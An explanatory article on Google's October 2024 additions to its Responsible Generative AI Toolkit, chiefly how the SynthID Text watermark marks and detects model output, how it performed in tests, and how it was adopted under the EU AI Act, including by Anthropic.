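# Google's October 2024 Expansion of Its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit: SynthID Text, Model Alignment and LLM Comparator

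## What Google released in October 2024, and why

The Responsible Generative AI Toolkit is a free public collection of guidance and software from Google for developers who build applications on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini. Google launched the toolkit on 21 February 2024 and expanded it on 23 October 2024. The main addition was SynthID Text, which hides a statistical watermark in the text a model generates. Google also added Model Alignment, a software library that uses a language model to rewrite the instructions developers give to a model, and made an older debugging tool easier to run on its cloud service.

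A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a single character. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) explains that at each step the model gives every possible next token a score, which is the percentage chance that it is the right one. The software then usually picks a token at random according to those chances, which engineers call sampling. If a model completing "My favourite fruit is" gives "mango" a 50 percent chance and "lychee" 30 percent, it will write "mango" about half the time over many runs. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on one token, so sampling almost always picks it. SynthID Text acts on this random choice, so it has more options to work with in the fruit sentence than in the one about France.

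A prompt is the text that a model receives and responds to. The user types some of it, but the developer often wraps the user's words in a template. For example, a template for summarising scientific papers in Google's safety tuning guidance describes an expert scientist picking out the key points, then leaves a blank for the article. Developers can change how an application behaves by rewording its template, without changing the model.

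A model consists of weights, the numbers set during training. When a company publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. People call such a model open-weight, or just open. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) distinguishes open models from open-source ones. Access to the weights is free, but the company's terms of use govern what people may do with them, and those terms don't have to be an open-source licence. For example, developers who use Gemma, Google's family of open models, agree to avoid harmful uses.

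### The toolkit and its four parts

Google released the toolkit on the same day as the first Gemma models, which helps explain its purpose. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs and change the filters later, but it loses most of that control once somebody else downloads the weights. At the launch, Google acknowledged that many existing safety tools were designed for models with restricted access and extra controls such as query filters. It held Gemma to a stricter standard than its proprietary models when evaluating the risk of abuse, because fewer mitigations exist for open models. With the toolkit, Google left some of the remaining safety work to the developers who would run Gemma and gave them tools for it.

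According to Google's launch post, *Gemma*, the first version of the toolkit had three parts: a method for using only a few examples to build safety classifiers (programs that separate acceptable text from harmful text), a tool for debugging models, and advice based on Google's experience with large language models. Google intended the toolkit for developers and researchers.

By September 2025 the collection had grown considerably. On the home page, Google's *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit*, the company divided it into four parts:

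| Part | Purpose | What Google listed |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Decide what an application should and should not generate, and tell users about it | Guidance on content policies, templates for model cards, the Secure AI Framework |
| Alignment | Bring a model's behaviour into line with those policies | Model Alignment, the Learning Interpretability Tool, guidance on further training |
| Evaluation | Measure safety, fairness and factual accuracy | LLM Comparator, advice on benchmarks and red teaming |
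| Safeguards | Filter inputs and outputs and protect users | SynthID Text, ShieldGemma, "agile" classifiers, Checks AI Safety, a text moderation service, Perspective API |

Model cards are short documents that describe a model's purpose and limitations, and red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. SynthID Text is a slightly odd fit among the safeguards because the other tools in that group check whether content is harmful or breaks a policy. A watermark doesn't block a harmful answer or make it less harmful, although the developer can later use it to trace the answer to the model.

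Most of this material is written for people who code, though Google sometimes addresses a wider audience. Its *Prompt debugging with LIT* recommends involving policy and legal staff when examining a model, because people with different expertise will notice different problems.

### Additions in May, July and October 2024

LLM Comparator is a web application for studying how two models, or two versions of a prompt, answer the same questions. Google released its code and added it to the toolkit on 14 May 2024, five months before the October expansion. Warkentin, Zhai and Peran (2024) announced this in *Introducing PaliGemma, Gemma 2, and an Upgraded Responsible AI Toolkit*, and illustrated the tool with a comparison of Gemma 1.1 and Gemma 1.0. Lists of the October additions often include LLM Comparator by mistake, which is easy to do because the toolkit's home page shows all the tools together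 without their release dates.

ShieldGemma followed on 31 July. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a set of safety classifiers based on the Gemma 2 models. It checks users' inputs to a model and the model's outputs for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google offered it in three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The smallest suits checks during a live conversation, while the two larger versions perform better but suit work where delay matters less.

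Ryan Mullins, a software engineer at Google, made the October announcement in *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM* (Mullins, 2024). He presented three items and did not mention LLM Comparator.

Google released SynthID Text first, through the toolkit and through Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains Transformers, a widely used software library for running them. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) announced the joint release the same day, in version 4.46.0 of Transformers. Developers can add the watermark with a small change to the code that generates text, but detecting it takes more work because they have to train a detector for their own watermark.

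The second item was the Model Alignment library. A developer says what is wrong with a model's answers, either as a general critique or as a set of guidelines, and Gemini or another language model uses the feedback to revise the prompt. The model's weights don't change. Mullins had in mind companies that need prompts to enforce their content policies. This is narrower than the library's name suggests, since "alignment" in AI research usually refers to the broad problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

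The last tool was the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), from Google's People + AI Research team (PAIR). LIT runs in a web browser and helps developers see why a model produced a particular output. Its main use for language models is debugging prompts. PAIR's *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* describes how LIT highlights the parts of a prompt that most influenced the answer, so that a developer can find an instruction that had too little influence, reword it and try again.

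Google already recommended LIT in the toolkit's documentation in July 2024, and it was probably the unnamed debugging tool of the February launch. In October, Mullins announced an easier way to run it on Google Cloud, using a ready-made software package that can serve any language model in the Hugging Face or Keras format. The version 1.3 notes in PAIR's *Releases* list Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Mistral as models that developers can now interpret with LIT's prompt-debugging workflows. This somewhat overstates LIT's support for Gemini, because Mullins specifies that the connection to Gemini supports generation only. A developer can test prompts on Gemini through LIT but cannot get the highlighting, which is the more useful half of the tool.

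The other two items also predated October. Google had been watermarking text in the Gemini app and website since May. Model Alignment's first version dates from 13 May 2024 and its second from 7 October, according to piwheels' *model-alignment* (2024), a listing in a repository of Python software. The October release therefore added little new technology. It mattered mainly because it widened access, above all to the watermark, which until then only Google could apply.

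### Google's reasons

Mullins said all the new tools were meant to work with any language model, so that developers could build responsibly "regardless of the model they choose". This broadened the toolkit's scope, since in February Google had described it as a way to create safer applications with Gemma.

Some of the tools come closer than others to working with "any model." Model Alignment comes closest, since nearly every language model takes a prompt. PAIR's *Model Alignment* supplies a ready-made connection to Gemini, and developers can write their own for other models. SynthID Text is more restrictive because it acts during sampling, so the developer has to control that step. Developers who run Gemma or Llama on their own machines can do this. Those who pay to send prompts to another company's closed model generally have to rely on that company to add a watermark. In practice, the October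 release served model makers and people who use open models.

Google also had a more specific reason for giving away the watermark. According to Euronews (2024), Pushmeet Kohli, vice president of research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said that other developers could now check whether a text had come from their own models. He made the same point in Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) and explained that developers can build the tool into their own systems and use their own private key, the secret number that determines the watermark's pattern.

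That aim is narrower than the announcement suggests. Its passage on SynthID Text opens with the question of whether it is difficult to tell human writing from AI writing. SynthID Text cannot settle that question for an arbitrary piece of text, because a developer's detector looks for that developer's watermark. If it finds none, a person, a different model, or the same model with the watermark switched off may have written the text. Hugging Face describes the purpose more exactly as helping developers determine whether a text came from their own model, without harming the quality of its output.

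One practical reason for the release is that a watermark in Gemini identifies only text from Gemini, so the method becomes more useful to the public as more companies adopt it. In May, Google DeepMind had spoken of bringing the technology to "the broader AI ecosystem" to help prevent widespread misuse. There was also some outside expectation, since Google, OpenAI, Meta and other companies had voluntarily committed in 2023 to developing tools for detecting AI-generated text, as Axios recalled. Mullins did not mention a commercial interest, but Google presumably had one, since two of his three items steer developers towards Gemini or Google Cloud.

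The watermark arrived later than planned. On 14 May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it would publish a detailed research paper that summer and release the code through the toolkit. In another post that month, *Building on our commitment to delivering responsible AI*, Google promised the code only "in the coming months". The paper appeared in *Nature* on 23 October, the same day as the code and about a month after the end of summer. The delay did little harm, and publishing the two together let outside researchers read Google's evidence and test the method at the same time.

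### Optional tools and binding rules

Despite the word "responsible" in its name, the toolkit is an offer to developers rather than a commitment by Google. Developers can build on Gemma without using any of it, and can remove SynthID Text after installing it. In its security guidance, Google calls alignment, adversarial evaluation and safeguards "only the starting blocks" and warns developers that they will probably also need to change their organisation's practices and monitoring.

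Google sets separate rules for itself. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes requirements that a product must meet before launch, reviews by senior staff, and the Frontier Safety Framework, which deals with risks from more powerful future models. Under one launch requirement, an application that generates audiovisual content must include a robust way to show where the content came from, such as SynthID, the family of watermarks that includes SynthID Text. The report does not state an equivalent rule for text there. These are all company policies, which product teams must follow but Google can revise.

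Outside developers accept Gemma's terms of use by using the model. These terms concern harmful uses and are closer to an obligation than anything in the toolkit.

### What is still on offer in late 2026

All three items from October 2024 were on the toolkit's home page in September 2025, and in June 2026 Google still had pages there for LIT and LLM Comparator. However, LLM Comparator's owner archived the project on 12 February 2026 and its code has been read-only since, according to the notice on PAIR's *LLM Comparator*. People can still copy and run the code, but corrections and new features are unlikely. Google still recommended the tool on its documentation page, *LLM Comparator*, four months after the project was archived. In August 2026, PAIR marked LLM Comparator as an archive in its list of projects but did not mark LIT.

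PAIR attached the disclaimer "This is not an official Google product" to both the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) and LLM Comparator. PAIR also describes LIT as a research project that a small team is developing.

Perspective API, one of the listed safeguards, is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that identifies "toxic" comments. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Perspective API team set 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and said that it would not help users move directly to a replacement. Both publishers and researchers had come to depend on the service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats its closure as a lesson about measurement infrastructure in language research, computational social science and the evaluation of language models. SynthID Text is less vulnerable to a shutdown because developers run the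 code themselves and hold their own keys. If Google stopped maintaining it, existing copies would still work, although somebody else would have to keep them compatible with newer software.

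## How SynthID Text marks and detects text

In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, the *Nature* paper that Google published alongside the code, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) choose to watermark text during generation. They weigh this against two other ways for a company to recognise its model's writing. The company could store everything the model produces and search it for matches, but that means keeping every user's conversations. It could also train a classifier to tell machine writing from human writing, but such classifiers do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, and may get worse as models write more like people.

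SynthID Text has three parts: a random seed generator, a rule for picking tokens and a formula for scoring a finished text. The seed generator comes from earlier watermarks. The main new part is the picking rule, called Tournament sampling.

### Choosing a token by tournament

Before each new token, the software feeds the last four tokens and the watermarking key into a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. This number is the seed for that step. Anyone with the key can recompute the seed later from the text alone.

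The software then uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a set of g-values, one for each round of the tournament. In Google's main setup, each g-value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. "Mango" might get a 1 in the first round and a 0 in the second, but it would get a new set of values if the four words before it were different. The watermark therefore doesn't consistently favour particular words that a reader could learn to spot.

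In a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token often appears several times. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher first-round g-value in each pair, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the four winners and compares their second-round g-values, which leaves two candidates for the final round. The winner becomes the next token.

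The number of candidates doubles with every extra round. Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds, or layers, in most of their experiments, which would require more than a billion candidates for each token. Fortunately, the software can calculate the winner's probabilities without drawing any candidates. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, give the formula for matches between two candidates. If a token has probability p before a round, its probability afterwards is

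p × (1 + g − G),

where g is the token's own g-value in that round and G is the combined probability of all tokens whose g-value is 1. The software can apply this once per round and then draw a single token from the result.

### A worked example

Suppose the model has only two options, token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4, and the tournament has one round. Both candidates are A with probability 0.36, both are B with probability 0.16, and there is one of each with probability 0.48. The g-values matter only when the candidates differ. There are four equally likely ways to assign them:

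| g-value of A | g-value of B | Probability that A is chosen | Average g-value of the chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | | **0.60** | **0.62** |

In the first row, A beats B, so A is chosen unless both candidates are B. In the second row, A is chosen only when both candidates are A. Averaged over the four rows, A keeps its original probability of 0.6. However, the chosen token's average g-value is 0.62, compared with 0.5 without the watermark, and the detector measures this gap.

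To check a text, the detector splits it into tokens, recomputes the seeds with the key, looks up each token's g-value in each round and averages these values. It doesn't need the model or the prompt, so detection takes little compute.

The size of the gap depends on how much choice the model had. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the expected g-value after one round as 3/4 − 1/4 × Σp² in *More Haste, Less Speed*. Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens, is the probability that the two candidates are the same token. When they are the same, the expected g-value stays at 1/2. When they differ, the winner has a g-value of 1 unless both candidates have 0, so the expected g-value is 3/4. For A and B, the formula gives 0.62 again. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, it would give about 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected for unmarked text.

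Suppose the model faces the same odds at every token of a 200-token text. The mean g-value of an unmarked text would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.035. A marked text with 0.6/0.4 choices would score about 3.4 standard deviations above 0.5 on average, and one with 0.99/0.01 choices only 0.14. With a threshold that allows a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detector would catch the first kind of text about 86 percent of the time and the second about 1.4 percent of the time, barely above the false-positive rate. Longer texts are easier to detect, but the distance from 0.5 in standard deviations grows only with the square root of the length. The text with 0.99/0.01 choices would need nearly 120,000 tokens to reach 3.4 standard deviations.

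Most text mixes predictable and unpredictable tokens, and nearly all the evidence of a watermark comes from the unpredictable ones. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to have lower entropy, meaning their next token is more predictable, and that training on human feedback can also reduce entropy. Developers can lower it further by turning down the temperature, which makes the model's most likely tokens even more likely to be chosen. Watermarks of this kind may therefore get harder to detect as models improve.

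### Why 30 rounds, and how to score them

Additional rounds provide more evidence from the same text. In the example with A and B, a second round raises the expected distance over 200 tokens from 3.4 to about 4.5 standard deviations. The second round adds less than the first, with an average g-value of about 0.606 instead of 0.62, because the first round has already reduced the uncertainty about which token will be chosen, for example by raising A's probability to 0.84.

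After enough rounds, further rounds add almost only noise. In *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026) proved that if a detector uses the plain mean, its true-positive rate rises with the number of rounds, peaks and then falls towards the false-positive rate. Chen and colleagues saw a small drop of this kind in practice on text from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, where detection fell from 85.5 percent with 25 rounds to 83.2 percent with 30.

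Two better scores avoid most of this problem. One is a weighted mean that counts the early rounds more heavily. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains this weighting as a way to keep the weak signal of the later rounds from diluting the strong signal of the first ones. The other is a Bayesian score, which is trained on marked and unmarked examples to estimate the probability that a text has the watermark. Omidi and colleagues proved that extra rounds never reduce detection under the Bayesian score, although they eventually stop helping. The Bayesian score takes more computing power, and Dathathri and colleagues used it for their main results.

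### Keeping the text undistorted

The table shows what "non-distortionary" means for a single token. Averaged over the random seeds, A keeps its probability of 0.6. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates Google's theorem that this holds for any number of rounds, as long as each match has two candidates. In a given context, though, the key fixes the seed, and A's probability might be 0.84 or 0.36.

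When the same four tokens occur twice in a response, the seed is the same both times, so the watermark favours the same tokens again and the text can get stuck in a loop. Dathathri and colleagues prevent this with repeated context masking. The software keeps a list of the four-token contexts it has already used and, when one comes up again, samples the next token in the ordinary way. Tokens chosen this way carry no watermark, so the detector in Google's code leaves them out of the score.

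In most of the experiments, the software cleared the list after each response. This guarantees that, on average over the keys, any single response is as probable as it would be without the watermark, but the guarantee doesn't extend to a group of responses. If a user asks the same question ten times, the same contexts will produce the same seeds and the answers will resemble each other more than usual. A developer can reduce this effect by keeping the list for longer, but this takes more computation and weakens detection because the software skips more steps.

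SynthID Text also has a distortionary setting, for developers who care more about detection than quality, that puts more than two candidates in each match. With three candidates in the example, the chosen token's average g-value rises from 0.62 to 0.68, but A's average probability falls from 0.6 to 0.588. The watermark is stronger because it shifts the model slightly towards its less likely words. Google uses the non-distortionary setting in Gemini.

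### Working with speculative sampling

Companies that serve large models often speed them up with speculative sampling. A small "draft" model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than producing them one by one. The large model accepts the proposed tokens up to the first one it rejects, which it replaces.

Watermarking complicates speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes tokens for a large model to accept or reject. Dathathri and colleagues offer one version that preserves the full watermark but may slow generation, and a faster version that may weaken detection. They tested the fast version with Gemma 7B as the large model and Gemma 2B proposing three tokens at a time, and the large model accepted about as many proposals as without a watermark.

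He and colleagues explain where the fast version loses its signal. The draft model and the large model use separate g-values, and the detector cannot determine which model supplied each token. One set of g-values leans towards 1 and the other is random, so Google's detector dilutes the evidence by taking a weighted average of the two scores. In their version, the key also determines the random number used to accept or reject each token the draft model proposes, which gives the detector a clue about which model supplied the token. This improved detection in their experiments without reducing the number of accepted proposals.

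### Google's tests of quality and speed

In the largest test, Google sent a random share of Gemini users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then analysed about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percent higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02 percent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Both rates are shares of the feedback that users gave. The real sample is therefore the number of responses that people bothered to rate, which is presumably much smaller than 20 million. (If the two rates are shares of the same total, they should also differ by the same number of percentage points, so the published figures probably reflect rounding or relative changes.)

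The result is still good evidence that the watermark didn't make Gemini noticeably worse in ordinary use, which was the main commercial worry. Ratings are less informative about problems users can't see. Someone asking about an unfamiliar subject may give a thumbs-up to a fluent answer with a wrong date. An average over all queries could also hide harm to a rare type of task, and users who rate one answer at a time won't notice that answers have become more alike.

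In a smaller, controlled test, raters compared Gemma 7B's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of English questions that call for explanations several sentences long. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. This test covers some of what thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings miss, because the raters saw both answers and judged correctness separately. Google published the ratings, so others can check the analysis. There was no significant difference on automated benchmarks either.

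The watermark also slows text generation only slightly. On Google's own AI chips, Gemma 7B took 15.527 milliseconds per token without it and 15.615 with 30 rounds, an increase of 0.57 percent. Two older watermarks added 0.26 and 0.28 percent. The extra work doesn't grow with the size of the model, so the percentage increase should be even smaller for a model the size of Gemini.

### Google's tests of detection

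Dathathri and colleagues compared SynthID Text with those two older methods, using the same seeds and context masking for all three. Gumbel sampling, which is non-distortionary, gives each token a random number and picks the token with the best combination of that number and its probability, so the seed fully determines the choice. Soft Red List, which is distortionary, uses the seed to divide the vocabulary into two groups and raises the probabilities of the tokens in one group.

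Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B generated the watermarked texts by answering ELI5 questions, and human answers from the same collection served as the unmarked texts. The researchers set the threshold so that 1 percent of the human answers would exceed it, then counted how many watermarked answers did. SynthID Text had a higher detection rate than Gumbel sampling at the same text length. For 400-token answers from Gemma 7B, Omidi and colleagues report rates of 85 percent for SynthID Text and 73 percent for Gumbel sampling. The advantage was larger when entropy was low and mostly disappeared when it was high. SynthID Text also detected far more texts than Soft Red List for the same loss of quality.

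Some of SynthID Text's lead over Gumbel sampling may come from its trained detector. He et al. calculated how much evidence of a watermark each method puts into a text in principle, and found that SynthID Text with 30 rounds falls slightly short of Gumbel sampling and would match it only with infinitely many rounds. They suggest that Google's Bayesian score may recover more of that evidence because it learns from examples what the model's probabilities usually look like.

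An 85 percent detection rate on 400 tokens, roughly 300 words, is useful for estimating how much of a large collection came from a model, but it is weaker evidence about one person's essay. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, a detector would wrongly flag about ten of every thousand human texts. To reduce errors, Google lets the detector abstain when the result is uncertain, which lowers the error rate on the remaining texts but leaves some without a verdict. The detection tests used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the watermark may be harder to detect in text from larger models.

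Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Nobody can easily force people who run open models to apply the watermark. Attackers may work out the pattern from a model's outputs, add it to text the model didn't write, or remove it. Paraphrasing the text with another language model also weakens the watermark. Light editing weakens it less, because changing one token affects only that token's g-values and the seeds of the next four.

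### What developers received, and who can detect Gemini's text

Google released the method in two forms. The code in Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text* (2024) reproduces the paper's method with Gemma and GPT-2, an older open model from OpenAI. This code is for research only, and its hash function is not guaranteed to be cryptographically secure. For products, Google DeepMind directs developers to the version in Hugging Face's Transformers library.

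A developer chooses the key, a list of numbers with one for each round. Hugging Face recommends 20 to 30 random numbers. The developer also sets how many tokens go into each g-value. The suggested setting is five, which covers the token itself and the four before it. A larger number makes the watermark easier to detect but more vulnerable to edits.

Google DeepMind includes a weighted-mean detector that needs no training, although developers must set suitable thresholds for texts of different lengths. The stronger Bayesian detector must be trained for each new key, and Hugging Face advises collecting at least 10,000 examples, some watermarked and some not. Several models can share one key and one detector if they split text into tokens the same way and the training examples cover all of them. The trained detector classifies text as "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain". Developers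 can adjust the two thresholds between these results to get the error rates they want, according to the Google documentation quoted in Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit*.

None of this lets an outsider check whether Gemini wrote something, because Google kept its own key private. Google has good reason to keep it secret, since anyone with the key could forge the watermark or edit a text until the watermark disappeared. But the public therefore depends on Google to run the test. In a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, Google first denied and then confirmed that text from its paid developer service carries the watermark. It also said that no public tool can verify that text, and that the open-source detector works only for models that developers host themselves with their own keys.

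Google had planned to offer such a tool. When it launched a verification website in 2025, it promised text detection "in the coming weeks" in a footnote to the announcement, *SynthID Detector*. By November 2026 the website was open to everyone, but Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* listed only images, video and audio as files the website could check.

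## How the watermark was received, tested and adopted

When Google released SynthID Text in October 2024, outside researchers liked that it was already running in Gemini and that they could now read the code. João Gante, an engineer at Hugging Face, told *MIT Technology Review* that he wanted to believe watermarking would become the standard. Hugging Face had helped release the tool, so he wasn't a neutral observer.

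John Thickstun, a more independent source who works on text watermarks at Cornell University, told Axios that AI text is much easier to detect when the engineers who build the model try to help. Axios called most of the alternative detection tools generally inaccurate, and some had led to false accusations of cheating. Thickstun also warned that a watermark detector gives only a probability, which teachers would have to interpret carefully.

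Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays of about 300 words each, 20 of which students copied straight from a watermarked model. At the rates reported for Gemma 7B (85 percent detection with 1 percent false positives), the detector would catch about 17 of the copied essays but also flag about 10 that students wrote themselves, so more than a third of the flagged essays would be false positives.

Thickstun also suggested using watermarks to estimate what share of the content on Facebook or X came from AI, which regulators had no way to tell. He thought this would become much easier if the five biggest providers of text and image models marked their output. The tool suits this use better than judging one student's work, because a known error rate can be corrected for across a whole platform but not in a single case.

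Most doubts concerned text that somebody had changed or that left the model little choice of words. Axios reported that translating or rewriting text made the watermark less reliable. *Hidden watermarks may help detect AI-written texts*, Mind Matters' summary of a *Nature* news article, explains that these problems arise because a text watermark can alter almost nothing except word choice.

Short texts were another problem. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open-sources AI text watermarking for Gemini* repeated Google DeepMind's claim that the method can work on as few as three sentences. That seems optimistic, since three sentences are perhaps 60 to 80 tokens and the detector missed about 15 percent of Gemma 7B's answers even at 400 tokens.

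Google conceded most of this. Kohli told Axios that the tool was very accurate but "not 100% foolproof", and in May Google DeepMind (2024) had written that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" and called it a building block for more reliable identification tools. This reasonably answers the doubts about editing and length, because a weak signal can still add to other evidence. It is a weaker answer to Axios' point that some providers will presumably always offer unmarked text, which a better detector would not fix. *Nature* published an editorial that week with a stricter standard in its title, *AI watermarking must be watertight to be effective*.

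### Comparisons with newer watermarks

The most detailed later comparison comes from Meta, which has a competing method. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents that method, which builds on Gumbel sampling. Gumbel sampling always produces the same answer from the same prompt and key, so TextSeal restores some variety by switching at random between two keys. The researchers had Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, answer 1,000 ELI5 questions and cut the answers to 400 tokens. For any given amount of variety between answers, TextSeal left a stronger signal than SynthID Text. It added 0.1 to 0.3 percent to generation time, against 0.4 to 1.1 percent for SynthID Text.

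Meta's choice of settings may explain some of this lead. Sander and colleagues ran SynthID Text with at most 20 rounds, while Google mostly used 30, and scored it with a plain average instead of Google's stronger Bayesian detector. TextSeal's detector used a second, smaller language model to estimate how much choice there was at each token, so that the more informative tokens could be given more weight. In a separate test of TextSeal, unmarked text would reach the typical score about once in 63,000 tries without this weighting and about once in 1.6 million with it.

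Sander and colleagues avoided the Bayesian detector because it "provides no controlled false-positive rate", which is probably their most important criticism of Google's system. With a plain statistical test, the g-values of unmarked text behave like coin flips whatever the subject, so the operator can calculate in advance which threshold will wrongly flag one text in a hundred or one in a million. But if a developer trains the Bayesian detector on answers to everyday questions and then uses it on legal contracts, the error rate may change without anyone noticing.

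How much this matters depends on the use. A company that checks its own typical output can measure the error rate on similar text and adjust the threshold. Schools and courts often deal with unfamiliar writing, and a false positive can do serious harm there. Developers can avoid the problem by using the weighted-mean detector that Google also released, but they will miss more watermarked texts. Sander and colleagues tested their own detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, and its false-positive rate never exceeded the rate they set.

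The researchers also tested documents that are only partly machine-written, which are common in practice, by placing 400 watermarked tokens inside longer Wikipedia texts. A detector that scored the whole document stopped detecting the watermark once the text reached about 4,000 tokens, but one that searched for watermarked passages still found it at 12,000 tokens, when only 3.3 percent of the text was watermarked. Even the searching detector did worse when the 400 tokens were split into five scattered pieces.

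A study for the European Commission (2026) assessed text-marking techniques in general and called the existing ones "promising". It examined how well each technique identifies AI text, withstands editing and works across different kinds of writing. It also covered how easily people can check for the mark and whether one detector could serve all providers. Researchers have shown that people can remove or forge watermarks of this kind, and the study includes resistance to forgery in its measure of reliability.

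### The European Union's marking rule

Google's largest rivals did not start marking their text just because the code was free. By August 2024, OpenAI had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year but was divided over releasing them, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. A company that marks its text while others don't may lose customers to them, so a legal duty on all providers reduces that risk.

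That duty came from Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal blog, quotes the requirement that providers' technical solutions be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". That qualification gives companies some leeway with text, because any watermark may fail in short or edited passages.

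Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Ahmed notes in *Complete Guide to EU AI Act Watermarking Requirements for Generative AI* that a law signed in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by more than a year but did not change this date. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

Independent academic experts drew up a voluntary code of practice with more than 100 participants from industry, academia and civil society, and adopted it on 10 June. Companies that follow it would be presumed to comply with the marking rule once the Commission approves the code. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by August, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

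### Anthropic's adoption and the objections to it

Anthropic chose what it calls "a version of" SynthID Text. It first disclosed this on a help page, which Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, took as a sign that the company saw the change as compliance rather than a new feature. Anthropic published a fuller explanation, *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), on 14 August. Claude models launched since 2 August mark their text in every country, and users can't turn the mark off. Anthropic said it applied the watermark worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit it by region.

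Anthropic later extended the watermark to older models. By early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models, going back to Claude Opus 3. For six of the older ones, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or either of two settings that limit which tokens the model can pick.

Many users were upset. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) points out that Google already seemed to be doing something similar with Gemini, which had caused much less fuss. The way Anthropic's customers found out and the lack of an off switch may have contributed to the stronger reaction.

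One complaint was that the watermark corrupts the text. Anthropic replied by comparing it to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves are just as random to the players, but someone who knows where in pi the game began can later recognise the sequence. Similarly, the watermark changes where Claude's randomness comes from and won't make it pick an odd word it would otherwise have avoided.

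This description fits the non-distortionary setting. There is less evidence for Claude. Anthropic said its internal tests showed no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it gave no figures and otherwise relied on Google's experiments with Gemini and Gemma. Outsiders can't easily check this claim because they have no unmarked version of the newest Claude models for comparison.

Programmers worried specifically about code, since one wrong token can break a program. Anthropic answered that code generally carries less of the watermark than prose, because it leaves less choice of words and symbols. Sander and colleagues provide some outside evidence, although they tested TextSeal rather than Claude. Their watermarked model scored one or two points lower on coding tests. On one test, they traced the extra failures to a missing line that imports a standard component. The differences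 were no larger than those from changing the random seeds and keys, so the lower scores may have been due to chance.

Anthropic also said that its watermark adds no tokens, has a negligible effect on speed and identifies only Claude, carrying no information about the user, their organisation or their conversation. The speed claim agrees with Google's and Meta's measurements. The privacy claim depends more on trust, because a company could in principle trace text by giving each customer a separate key.

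Other critics asked what a detected watermark would prove. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that text may trigger the detector even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Anthropic later explained that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect, while a translation carries the watermark throughout because Claude chose every word. If a researcher wrote a paper in Polish and had Claude translate it, the translation would be marked even though all the ideas were hers.

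Earp and three colleagues (2026) argue in *Watermarks are not the solution* that this problem would remain even if detection were perfect. Editors and teachers mostly want to know how much thinking a person contributed, and AI-influenced wording may be a poor guide to that. The companies don't really dispute this. Sharma (2026) reports in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that OpenAI acknowledges its own detector can't determine how much a person contributed.

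Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, worries about the opposite mistake, that people will put too much trust in content that a tool marks as genuine. Anthropic warns on its help page that text without a detectable mark may still come from AI, but a reader who sees only the result of a check may never read that warning.

### OpenAI's textGrain

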